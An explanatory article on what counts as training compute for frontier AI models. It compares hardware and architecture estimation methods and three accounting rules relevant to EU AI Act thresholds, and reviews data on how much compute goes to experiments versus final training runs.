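# What counts as training compute for a frontier AI model

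## What is training compute, and why does its boundary matter?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to produce an AI model. Researchers use it to compare models across years and companies, and the European Union uses it to decide which developers have extra duties under its AI Act. In principle the operations can simply be counted, but it is hard to decide which ones belong to which model. A developer runs experiments before the main run, loses work when machines fail, has one model write training data for another, and often builds a new model on the weights of an old one. The same model can therefore have several arithmetically correct totals, depending on which of this work is included.

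### Operations, parameters and tokens

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which at its top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s would perform 1.9e20 FLOP (1.9 times 10 to the power of 20) in a week.

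A language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed scheme for combining them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the model predicts the next token from the tokens before it. During training, a backward pass then traces the error in that prediction back through the network to calculate whether each parameter should increase or decrease. A finished model needs only forward passes to answer a user.

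A forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the product is added to a running sum. (Some engineers count the multiplication and addition as a single operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for the research organisation's database of AI models, converts such counts to two, in line with how chip makers state their speeds.) The backward pass takes about 4 FLOP, twice as much, because it needs two rounds of multiply-adds: one carries the error back to earlier layers, and the other works out the change to the weights. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

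Of the 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 compute the changes to the weights. If a developer holds part of a network fixed while training the rest, that part doesn't need those 2, so *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, counts 4 for it. When a model generates text during its own training, writing the text takes 2 operations per parameter per token, plus another 6 if the model then learns from it.

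Mixture-of-experts models, a common design, split part of the network into many subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The idle experts do no arithmetic for that token, so only the active parameters count toward training compute. A model with 500 billion parameters, 50 billion of them active per token, uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary "dense" model with 50 billion parameters.

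### From experiments to release

The developer of a frontier model starts with experiments, training smaller models to test architectures, data mixtures and settings. It also gathers and filters data, often with the help of other models, and may have a model write some of it (synthetic data). Then comes pretraining, the first large stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of data. Post-training is all later training of the same model. It includes supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs (rollouts), a grader or a second model scores them, and the model learns from the scores. The developer runs evaluations and safety tests before release. The final training run is the pretraining and post-training that produced the released weights. Development compute is much wider and covers all the compute the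 developer uses for research and model building, including experiments and unreleased models, but not the compute used to serve users.

Real training pipelines are more complicated than that. According to its model card, Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B*, which has 1.23 billion parameters, was pruned, meaning that parts of a network were removed. During pretraining, it also learned from the output scores of two larger Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Training one model on another's outputs or output probabilities is called distillation. The model then went through several rounds of post-training. Measurement cannot settle whether any of the larger models' computation should count toward the small model's total.

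When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, so counting only pretraining gave nearly the right total. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training for step-by-step reasoning, all of which can use a lot of compute and fall wholly or partly outside a count of pretraining alone.

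### Two ways of measuring

The hardware method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips wait for data from memory and for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical of large runs spread over many chips.

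A chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the speed. Nvidia's H100 reaches nearly 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, so an outsider who guesses the wrong format will be off by a factor of two. Epoch AI and the European Commission nevertheless count an 8-bit operation and a 32-bit operation as one each. Erben and colleagues defend this practice because, at the same number of FLOP, a model trained in 32-bit precision performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit. They are less consistent about experimental networks with one-bit weights, for which they suggest cutting the 6 in the compute formula to as little as 0.16, because they derive that number from energy use, not from a count of operations.

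The architecture method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens count again each time the model processes them. The formula omits the work of comparing each token with the others in the same text, which grows with the text's length. This omission is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues obtained 3.8e25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06e25 from a detailed calculation. They warn that training mainly on sequences above 100,000 tokens would require the detailed calculation. The Commission considers the short formula safe when the parameter count is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. At 131,000 tokens, one twelfth is about 11,000, so any language model of practical size would pass this test.

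The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) work through both methods on real but unnamed models. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.8e9 × 3.3e12 ≈ 7.5e22 FLOP

For Model H, a language model with about 1 billion parameters, the Commission had 370,000 hours of H100 time, and it assumed a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and a utilisation of 50 per cent:

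370,000 × 3,600 × 989e12 × 0.5 ≈ 6.5e23 FLOP

By these figures, the smaller model took almost nine times as much compute as the larger one. Some of that difference may be real, but a cross-check suggests that some of it comes from the change of method.

Model A's details match the description of Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini that the hosting service Replicate reproduces: 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens, and 512 H100s running for seven days. At 50 per cent utilisation, the hardware method gives about 1.5e23 FLOP, double the Commission's figure. The two results would match at roughly 25 per cent utilisation, which is within the ordinary range, so a poor guess at utilisation could account for the whole difference.

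Model H is harder to explain. Its chip hours match those of Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta says it pretrained on up to 9 trillion tokens. For that model, the architecture method gives about 6.6e22 FLOP, a tenth of the Commission's number. The two estimates would agree only if utilisation were about 5 per cent, far below the usual range. Meta's token count covers only pretraining, so post-training and extra work connected with pruning and distillation may account for part of the difference. Meta publishes no breakdown that would show whether they do. If the match is right, the compute of Llama 3.2 1B is uncertain by a factor of ten, even though the model is small and fairly well documented.

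That is an outlier. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both, and found a mean difference of a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators take the geometric mean. The typical difference is probably a little larger than 1.4, because developers who publish that much detail are likely to be careful and the two estimates are not always independent. A standard measure of utilisation compares the tokens processed per second with the most the chips could process for that architecture. Multiplying chip hours by this measure gives a result close to 6 × parameters × tokens.

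The larger disagreements tend to be about scope. Chip hours cover everything that ran on the chips during those hours, including rollouts, graders, training lost to crashes, and intermediate results that the software computed twice to save memory. The utilisation figure has to reflect all that work too, or the estimate will leave some of it out. The hardware method cannot separate one activity from another, and it misses whatever ran on somebody else's machines, for example when a developer pays for answers from an outside model. The architecture method captures only what the analyst puts into the formula. If the analyst enters only the pretraining tokens, the result is pretraining compute, however much reinforcement learning came afterwards. Each further phase needs its own term, with 2 in place of 6 where the model only generates. These separate terms also let the method estimate the compute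 used by a single technique.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture, because estimating from hardware usually requires a guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators, who could demand the logs and would not need to see a company's architecture or data.

### What the figure is for

One purpose of counting training compute is to predict capability. Scaling laws are statistical regularities that link a model's compute to its error at predicting text, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. Heim and Koessler argue from these laws for counting pretraining alone, because researchers fitted the laws to pretraining compute, fine-tuning added little to the total, and downstream users repeatedly fine-tune the same base model. They also acknowledge that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training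 compute would. Leaving post-training out of the count misses this gain, but including it would add only a few per cent to the total, which would not reflect the gain either. The claim that fine-tuning adds little compute dates from 2024 and has held up least well of the three reasons, now that some developers devote large amounts of compute to reinforcement learning.

People who track trends in training compute mostly need the boundary to stay the same. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. A count that leaves out the same fraction of compute every year still gives the right growth rate, but if the missing fraction grows, the count understates growth.

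A legal threshold needs a measure that developers can calculate before release and cannot easily reduce by moving work into an uncounted stage. The Commission chose compute partly because it combines model size and data size into one number that companies can estimate fairly easily, though the Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treats compute as a stand-in until better measures of capability mature.

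The boundary also affects estimates of the cost of entry, which is what a newcomer would have to spend to build a comparable model. The widest boundary seems right for this purpose, since an hour of failed experiments costs as much as an hour of the final run. But it gives the cost of being first, and a company that follows a published recipe can skip many of the experiments that went into it.

Different rules suit these different uses. The main candidates are to count only the compute that directly updates the final weights, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, or all compute used in the project.

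All of these figures count raw operations, but training methods have improved, so an operation in 2026 achieves more than one did in 2020. "Effective compute" adjusts for this. If a new method needs only 1e24 FLOP to match what an older one achieved with 1e25, a model trained with the new method on 1e24 FLOP has an effective compute of 1e25 by the older standard. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than the raw count, but much harder to measure, since somebody has to establish how much compute each improvement saves. The boundary problem remains, because the adjustment still needs a raw total to multiply. The adjustment can even make the problem worse, because many of the better methods come from experiments. If the raw total includes those experiments and is then multiplied by the efficiency gains they produced, the same work is counted twice.

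## By what rule can one decide which computation counts?

The Frontier Model Forum and the Joint Research Centre study, which was written by outside experts, would count only computation that directly updates the final model's weights (the parameter-update rule). EU lawmakers put a wider test in the AI Act's preamble, which covers computation meant to make the model more capable (the capability rule). Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count everything the development project used, with a few exemptions (the whole-project rule). All three rules were proposed with legal thresholds in mind, so the debate is mostly about what a regulator can check and what a company can hide, and less about what best explains a model's abilities.

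### Counting what updates the weights

The Frontier Model Forum gives the shortest version of the parameter-update rule. It excludes discarded branches, the versions of a model that a developer tries and abandons, because information from them is "not explicitly included in the final model". The word "explicitly" matters because developers run such branches to learn which settings work, and what they learn shapes the final model.

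The Forum also excludes recomputation, in which training software calculates intermediate results a second time to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token, a third more. The Forum excludes these operations because they do not make the resulting model any better. This argument is about capability, though, and the repeated operations do feed directly into the weight updates.

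The Forum treats the networks in a product as one model if they were trained together. If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains the combination further, all of the computation counts towards one model. A chat model and a safety filter that were never trained together count as two models, each with its own total. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. If several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the Forum would have the developer report only the best one in each period, for example every six months.

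### The Joint Research Centre study's procedure

Erben and colleagues turn the same idea into a procedure for regulators. They begin with what they call default inclusion: every component counts unless it meets a stated ground for exclusion, and the ground is that it does not directly contribute to updating the deployed model's parameters. For doubtful techniques they ask two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
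2. Does it create inputs made for this particular model, which depend on the model's current state?

A computation counts only if the answer to at least one of the two questions is yes. In practice, this is close to exclusion by default, because a new technique that passes neither test does not count, and nobody has to argue for an exemption.

The second question makes the rule much wider than its name suggests. Erben and colleagues illustrate it with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, the program used about 5.4e13 FLOP to search through possible continuations, while learning from that move took about 1e11. Counting only weight updates would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the positions it produced suited the program at that stage of its training and would have been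 much less useful to a different network. They exclude data that any other developer could train on just as well. But reusability is a matter of degree, and they do not say how reusable data must be to be excluded.

The next step is to combine the hardware and architecture estimates, and the study is inconsistent about how. Its main text uses the geometric mean and its annex, a draft of guidance for developers, the harmonic mean. For two estimates a and b:

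geometric mean = √(a × b)

harmonic mean = 2ab / (a + b)

When the two estimates differ by the typical factor of 1.4, the choice of mean hardly matters, because the geometric mean is 1.18 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 1.17 times. When they differ by a factor of ten, as they seem to for Llama 3.2 1B, the geometric mean is 3.2 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is 1.8 times. The harmonic mean is never higher than the geometric mean, so it favours the developer. This advantage grows as the estimates diverge, which is also when they are least trustworthy.

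The last step is a significance threshold. A developer need not track operations in detail if together they take less than 20 per cent of total training compute. The developer certifies that they stay below that share and keeps records. The regulator can still require a particular technique to count towards the total, which implies that the others do not. Erben and colleagues derived the threshold from the geometric mean of two typical estimates, which is about 18 per cent above the lower one. They rounded this up to 20 per cent and treated anything smaller as within measurement error.

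That derivation is weak because measurement error can go in either direction, while an omission always lowers the total. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties. A model with a true total of 1.2e25 FLOP could be reported as 9.6e24, below the threshold, if its developer leaves out the permitted 20 per cent. The paper argues that compute thresholds work in factors of ten, so even a doubling from 2e25 to 4e25 is tolerable. This is reasonable only for models far from the threshold. A developer also has to measure the small operations at least roughly before it can certify that they are small.

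### Counting what was meant to raise capability

The capability rule comes from a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the purpose of an EU law. In the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the cumulative amount of computation includes all activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Generating data changes no weights, so the capability rule counts computation that the parameter-update rule excludes. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out reusable synthetic data but concede that the recital lists it. On this point, their study is better read as a proposal for what the law should count than as a description of current law.

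The main argument for the lawmakers' rule is that they wanted the total to approximate capability. If the count omits an activity that makes models more capable, the approximation gets worse as developers do more of it. But adding the activity's compute does not necessarily fix the approximation. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably estimate from an outside model's compute how much its data improves another model. Merging two trained models also adds up their compute without a proportional gain in capability.

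The test of intention also has problems. The compute used to generate synthetic data counts even if the data turns out to be useless, because the developer meant it to improve the model. Safety training that happens to make the model better at following instructions arguably doesn't count. Experiments are harder to classify, because a developer runs them to find a better recipe for the final model but trains separate, smaller models along the way. The recital's examples don't settle whether experiments count, and the word "includes" leaves the list open. The European Commission's later guidelines itemise what counts and what does not.

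### Counting the whole project

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for regulators and standards bodies, without tying them to any particular law:

1. Count all the technical costs and compute that the developer spends on the project. This covers data curation, discarded versions, testing and the training of teacher models, but not salaries or the purchase of hardware.
2. Leave out existing open resources, such as models and datasets, that the developer obtained from others for free.
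3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, for example removing child sexual abuse material from training data.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach, as when a developer buys answers from another company's closed model.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
6. Set independent thresholds for cost and compute, either of which can trigger the legal duties.
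7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly, for instance every three or six months.

This is the February 2025 version. A revision that July refers to compute upstream of the final AI system. This wording may be narrower, since the first version described some discarded branches as not upstream.

Open resources are exempt partly because it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into them. Casper and colleagues add that anyone can download these resources, so they represent a level of capability available to everyone without effort. But the exemption would let a company publish a half-finished model, download it and continue training with the count reset to zero. To prevent this, they suggest that regulators count the compute behind anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for example within six months, and treat companies in a formal partnership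 as one developer, though a company could still avoid a six-month rule by waiting seven months.

Separate thresholds for cost and compute address a different kind of evasion. A developer could stay under a compute threshold alone by using more human-written training data, which is expensive but takes no compute, or under a cost threshold alone by using more machine-written data, which takes a lot of compute but little money.

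The exemption for safety work is the most disputed of the seven. Casper and colleagues don't want a threshold to discourage companies from reducing risk. Erben and colleagues warn against exempting safety techniques at all, because these are hard to separate from capability techniques and can make a model more capable. Casper and colleagues see the same problem and would make developers justify each exemption in the itemised report. The warning seems right for training, since developers usually teach a model to refuse criminal requests and to be helpful in the same stage. It is less convincing for testing, because a test for dangerous knowledge doesn't change the model's weights. Neither of the narrower rules would count such a test, and the whole-project rule needs to exempt it only because its first principle is so broad.

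### Gaming and the case for a narrow count

Casper and colleagues object to narrow rules mainly because developers can game them. If a law exempts an activity, companies have a reason to move compute into it. Casper and colleagues criticize the Frontier Model Forum by name for excluding discarded branches and recomputation and for counting only jointly trained parts. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. The model had learned from the outputs of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, and the figure did not include R1's training. They could not tell how much this left out, because the paper that introduced R1 did not report its development costs. The developer gave the figure in a technical report, with no threshold at stake, so the example illustrates how gaming could work but is not evidence that anyone has done it.

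Erben and colleagues accept that developers could comply with any definition on paper while defeating its purpose, and they offer three safeguards. First, the hardware estimate sets an upper limit on the architecture estimate, but only for the machines and period the developer reports. Second, a regulator can look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, though a better training method would have the same effect as undeclared compute. The third safeguard is stronger because it does not depend on the compute figure. The AI Act lets the Commission apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, but somebody has to assess each model individually.

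A whole-project count can also be gamed, because a company that develops five models at once can assign a large shared experiment to whichever is furthest from the threshold. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some ambiguity about basic research is unavoidable and rely on the itemised report to expose abuse.

One can accept all of this and still favor the narrow rule. Erben and colleagues first consider what an outsider can measure. A purchased dataset may carry no sign of which model wrote it or how many rejected drafts that model produced. They also want comparable totals. If one company generates its data in-house and another buys the same data, a count that includes only in-house compute would give two equally capable models different totals. Casper and colleagues would have the buyer estimate the compute used to produce the data, which makes the totals comparable in principle but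 less certain.

Erben and colleagues argue that the bar for including a technique should be high because every inclusion complicates monitoring. But they also say that any major developer keeps careful account of its compute, which suggests that large companies could report more fully without much trouble. Small companies mostly fall below the compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 1e25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, counting only the final large run and excluding staff, and they note that falling prices will bring more companies over any fixed threshold.

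The last argument is that a wide count penalises research. If compute spent on failed ideas counts, a company near the threshold can stay below it by trying fewer ideas. Erben and colleagues add that experiments advance the field as a whole, but this is doubtful when a company keeps the results secret. The penalty would in any case affect few developers. A company whose final run already uses several times 1e25 FLOP gains nothing under the AI Act by experimenting less.

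Of these proposals, the itemised report is the easiest to defend because it is useful whichever rule a regulator adopts. It lists training, data generation, experiments and outside models separately, so a reader can work out the total under any of the three rules, which a single figure doesn't allow.

### A test case

Suppose a company wants its model to be good at mechanical engineering. Before training, it runs non-AI fluid-dynamics software on thousands of designs for pumps and turbine blades and turns the results into worked problems. The simulations take 2e24 FLOP, the final training run takes 9e24, and there is no other computation.

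The parameter-update rule gives a total of 9e24, because the simulations change no weights and do not depend on the model's state, and a competitor could train on the same problems. The capability rule gives 1.1e25, because the company ran the simulations to make the model better at engineering, and recital 111 does not limit the count to computation by AI models. The whole-project rule also gives 1.1e25, but would give 9e24 if a university had published the simulations for anyone to use. The EU's threshold of 1e25 lies between the two results.

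Suppose the company instead runs the simulations during reinforcement learning. The model proposes blade designs, the same software scores them, and the model learns from the scores. The results now depend on the model's current state, so the answer to Erben and colleagues' second question becomes yes. Their total rises to 1.1e25, although the software does the same amount of arithmetic. But the simulations make up only 18 per cent of that total, so the 20 per cent allowance could exclude them again.

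A different problem with the two wider rules is that they can give identical models different totals. If the company had built its worked problems from wind tunnel measurements instead, it could have ended up with the same training data and the same model. The total would then be 9e24 under all three rules, but only the parameter-update rule also gives 9e24 for the original model.

### Verdicts by component

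In the table, the parameter-update column follows Erben and colleagues, and the whole-project column follows the February 2025 version of the principles. "Open" means that the wording of recital 111 does not settle whether the computation counts. Under the whole-project rule, open resources that the developer got from others for free never count.

| Component | Parameter-update rule | Capability rule | Whole-project rule |
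|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rollouts in reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experiments and discarded versions | No | Open | Yes |
| Work lost in failed runs | No | Open | Yes |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training a teacher model | No | Open | Yes |
| Running a teacher for its output probabilities | Yes | Open | Yes |
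| Training a reward model or other auxiliary model | No, unless both models train each other | Open | Yes |
| Earlier models whose weights the new one starts from | Largest one only | Open | Yes |
| Work only to reduce societal risk | Yes, if it updates the weights | No | No |

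## Do experiments and ablations count?

Before a developer commits months of chip time to a final run, it trains many models that nobody outside the company will ever use. For a scaling test, it trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their results and uses it to predict how a large model built the same way would perform. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one ingredient, such as a data source or a feature of the architecture, and train again to see the effect. Developers also rehearse the final run with larger trial runs, often called "derisking runs", because mistakes at that stage waste less compute. Some complete models also stay inside the company, because they performed worse than hoped or because researchers only wanted them for internal tests.

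Of the three rules, only the whole-project rule clearly counts this work, and the choice can change a total several times over.

### The price of DeepSeek-V3

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI put the cost of training its mixture-of-experts model at $5.576 million. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, training on longer texts another 119,000, and post-training 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The report says the figure covers only the official training, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". Those experiments included tests of the model's training objective, of its method for spreading work evenly among the experts, and of low-precision arithmetic.

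Readers often take the figure for the cost of developing the model. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, compares it with an estimated $50–100 million for GPT-4, a gap that depends on what each number covers. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, put the hardware and energy for GPT-4's final run at $40 million, and the hardware for its whole development at $90 million. DeepSeek's figure is about a seventh of the first number and a sixteenth of the second, but only the first has the same scope. (The accounting still differs, because Cottier and colleagues spread the purchase price of chips over their useful life, which on average gives about half the cost of renting them.)

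The exclusion could also affect whether a model crosses a legal threshold. By the short formula, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 6 × 37e9 × 14.8e12 ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP, about a third of the EU's threshold of 1e25. If the excluded work took a little over twice as much compute as the final run, counting the whole project would put the model above the threshold.

### What the Allen Institute measured

The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the open OLMo models, has published how much compute its experiments used. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 813 experimental runs behind a series of models with up to 13 billion active parameters. Researchers used these runs to stabilise training, compare starting values for the weights, and choose settings and data mixtures. The experiments used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity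 and the full training runs used 913, so experiments made up a third of the total. About 70 per cent of the experiments' environmental impact came from work on the two largest model sizes, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The boundary is debatable even here. The 913 megawatt-hours include the energy for six models that the institute trained in full for internal experiments and never released. If these models count as experiments, the experimental share rises from 33 to 40 per cent.

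Experiments took a far higher share in the next generation, Olmo 3, which comes in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each with an instruction-following version and a reasoning version. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole family. Experiments, including failed runs, took 82.2 per cent of that, and the final runs took 17.8 per cent. In the table, mid-training is a shorter round of training on selected data after pretraining, and preference optimisation trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

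| Stage of Olmo 3 | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Experiments (GPU-hours) | Share of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285,000 | 2,790,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,000 | 2,419,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,000 | 278,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimisation | 2,000 | 65,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,000 | 1,297,000 | 91.8% |
| Total | 1,485,000 | 6,850,000 | 82.2% |

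Experiments' share of the total rose from a third in the earlier study to about four fifths, and the rise is nearly the same if one measures energy in both years. Morrison, Smith and Strubell give the earlier figure as about 50 per cent, but that is a percentage of final training, not of the total.

They attribute the growth to the number of stages, since each stage has its own settings to test, but that can only be part of the explanation. Without the post-training stages, experiments would still make up 79 per cent of the GPU-hours, and in pretraining alone their share is double the earlier one-third. The institute seems to have experimented more at every stage, including the ones it already knew well.

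Two honest dollar figures for this project also differ widely. *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's technical report, puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, based on 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour. At that price, the 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole family come to $16.7 million, though that total also covers the other versions.

### What companies spend

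Frontier companies publish nothing this detailed, so outsiders estimate how much of a company's total compute spending went to the final runs of released models.

Epoch AI estimated how much of OpenAI's 2024 spending on development compute went to final training runs. Press reports, based on documents for investors, gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure, for a total of $5 billion. (With three years, the total would be $6 billion.) It then estimated that the final runs for models OpenAI released or announced between roughly the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025 cost about $500 million, or 10 per cent of the total. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work.

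That 10 per cent depends heavily on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give about $390 million, most of the final-run total. For other models, Epoch used ranges of FLOP, some of them very wide, such as 1e24 to 1e26 for the video generator Sora Turbo. The investor documents date from September 2024, so the spending for the last quarter was a projection.

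Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used these figures to extend the comparison. A company pays for compute some months before it releases the resulting model, so they matched each spending period to releases one quarter later. They matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 to its 2025 releases, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 to its releases from October 2024 to September 2025.

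They converted each model's training compute into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, a run of 1e24 FLOP on Nvidia H800 chips at 25 per cent utilisation takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Since outsiders don't know the utilisation or price, Denain and Wu ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges of 15 to 35 per cent for utilisation in pretraining and fine-tuning, and $1.50 to $3 an hour for price. Each draw applied the same price and utilisation assumptions to all models, because they judged that these depend mostly on the market and the period. A wrong guess therefore shifts the cost estimate for every model in the same direction, so the errors don't average out.

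For MiniMax, final runs came to 22.6 per cent of $141 million, or about $32 million. For Z.ai, they came to 12.3 per cent of $216 million, or about $27 million. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's share at 9.6 per cent.

The MiniMax figure is the least certain, because much of it comes from a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training compute they had to guess. Their median is $18 million, with a 90 per cent interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this estimate reasonable partly because Hailuo brought in a third of MiniMax's revenue. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, close to Z.ai's, but that is too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs and leaves its experiments in the total. They also describe the $18 million as about 40 per cent of MiniMax's final-run compute, although it is more than half of the $32 million estimated for those runs.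 Medians from a simulation need not add up exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the 22.6 per cent is less precise than it looks.

Another inconsistency concerns utilisation during reinforcement learning, which is 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. The geometric midpoint of the appendix range is about a third of the main text's, so using it would make the same reinforcement learning cost about three times as much and raise the final-run shares. Z.ai's share may be too high, though, because its disclosed total leaves out the cost of hardware it owns.

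All three percentages are shares of spending. A dollar spent on experiments usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final runs, because chips sit idle between experiments and while researchers look for bugs. Suppose final runs take 10 per cent of spending and everything else reaches half their utilisation. The final runs' share of FLOP is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or 18 per cent. Lower utilisation in experiments therefore makes the gap between experiments and final runs smaller in FLOP than in spending, though Morrison, Smith and Strubell mistakenly write that it would make the gap larger.

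They also cite the company figures as support for their 82 per cent. The numbers are similar, but the companies' totals include synthetic data generation and basic research, while the Olmo 3 percentage leaves out data generation. In both cases final runs are a minority of development compute, but the figures cannot be used to estimate the experimental share to within a few percentage points.

### Older multipliers

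Analysts used to assume much less experimentation. Cottier and colleagues estimated the full development compute of four well-known models by multiplying the compute of the final training run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. The factor covered experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning.

The evidence behind it was thin and mostly from 2020 to 2022. The smaller versions of GPT-3 add 14 per cent to the compute of the largest one, which is a minimum for that project. In the project that produced BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, smaller models took about 63 per cent of the compute, so the total was 2.7 times that of the largest model. Meta's developers put the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of its largest run. An estimate for all of Meta's AI infrastructure had one unit of experimentation for every two of training, so the two together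 were 1.5 times training alone.

| Developer | Unit | Final runs' share of the total | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models up to 2023 (Cottier and colleagues) | Compute | 45% (25–83%) | 2.2 (1.2–4) |
| Allen Institute, earlier OLMo models | Energy | 67% | 1.5 |
| Allen Institute, Olmo 3 | GPU-hours | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 | Spending | 22.6% | 4.4 |
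| Z.ai, 2024–25 | Spending | 12.3% | 8.1 |

All four recent multiples are above the older range. Some of the increase comes from a wider scope, since the older factor covers the work behind one model and the company figures cover everything called research. But the Allen Institute measured its own projects both times, and its multiple nearly quadrupled, so experimentation probably grew too. The OpenAI figure may be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, a smaller research share than in 2024. How it divided the research half between experiments and final runs is unknown.

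### Lessons that serve many models

The best argument for leaving experiments out is that they produce lessons learnt by humans, who apply them to every later model they build. If the researchers publish those lessons, other companies apply them to their models too, so the lessons don't belong to any single model.

DeepSeek-V3's two main architectural features came from DeepSeek-V2, where the developer had already shown that they worked. In that sense, the whole training of V2 was an experiment for V3. But V2 was also a released model with its own training total, so adding its compute to V3's would count the same operations twice. Dividing the compute between them would require deciding how much of V2 was a product and how much was a test.

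Dividing experiments within one model family is not much easier. Splitting Olmo 3's 6.85 million GPU-hours of experiments in proportion to the final runs brings the total for the 7-billion-parameter models to 1.5 million GPU-hours. Splitting them equally between the two model sizes brings it to 3.7 million. Neither method is wrong, but if a threshold fell between these totals, the choice of method would determine whether the models exceeded it.

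The compute used in experiments is also a poor measure of capability. Two experiments of the same size add the same compute to the total, even if one leads to a large improvement and the other to none. A failed experiment may still be useful because it rules out an idea, but an experiment's value has no fixed relation to its FLOP. For a final run, by contrast, scaling laws at least roughly link more compute to a better model.

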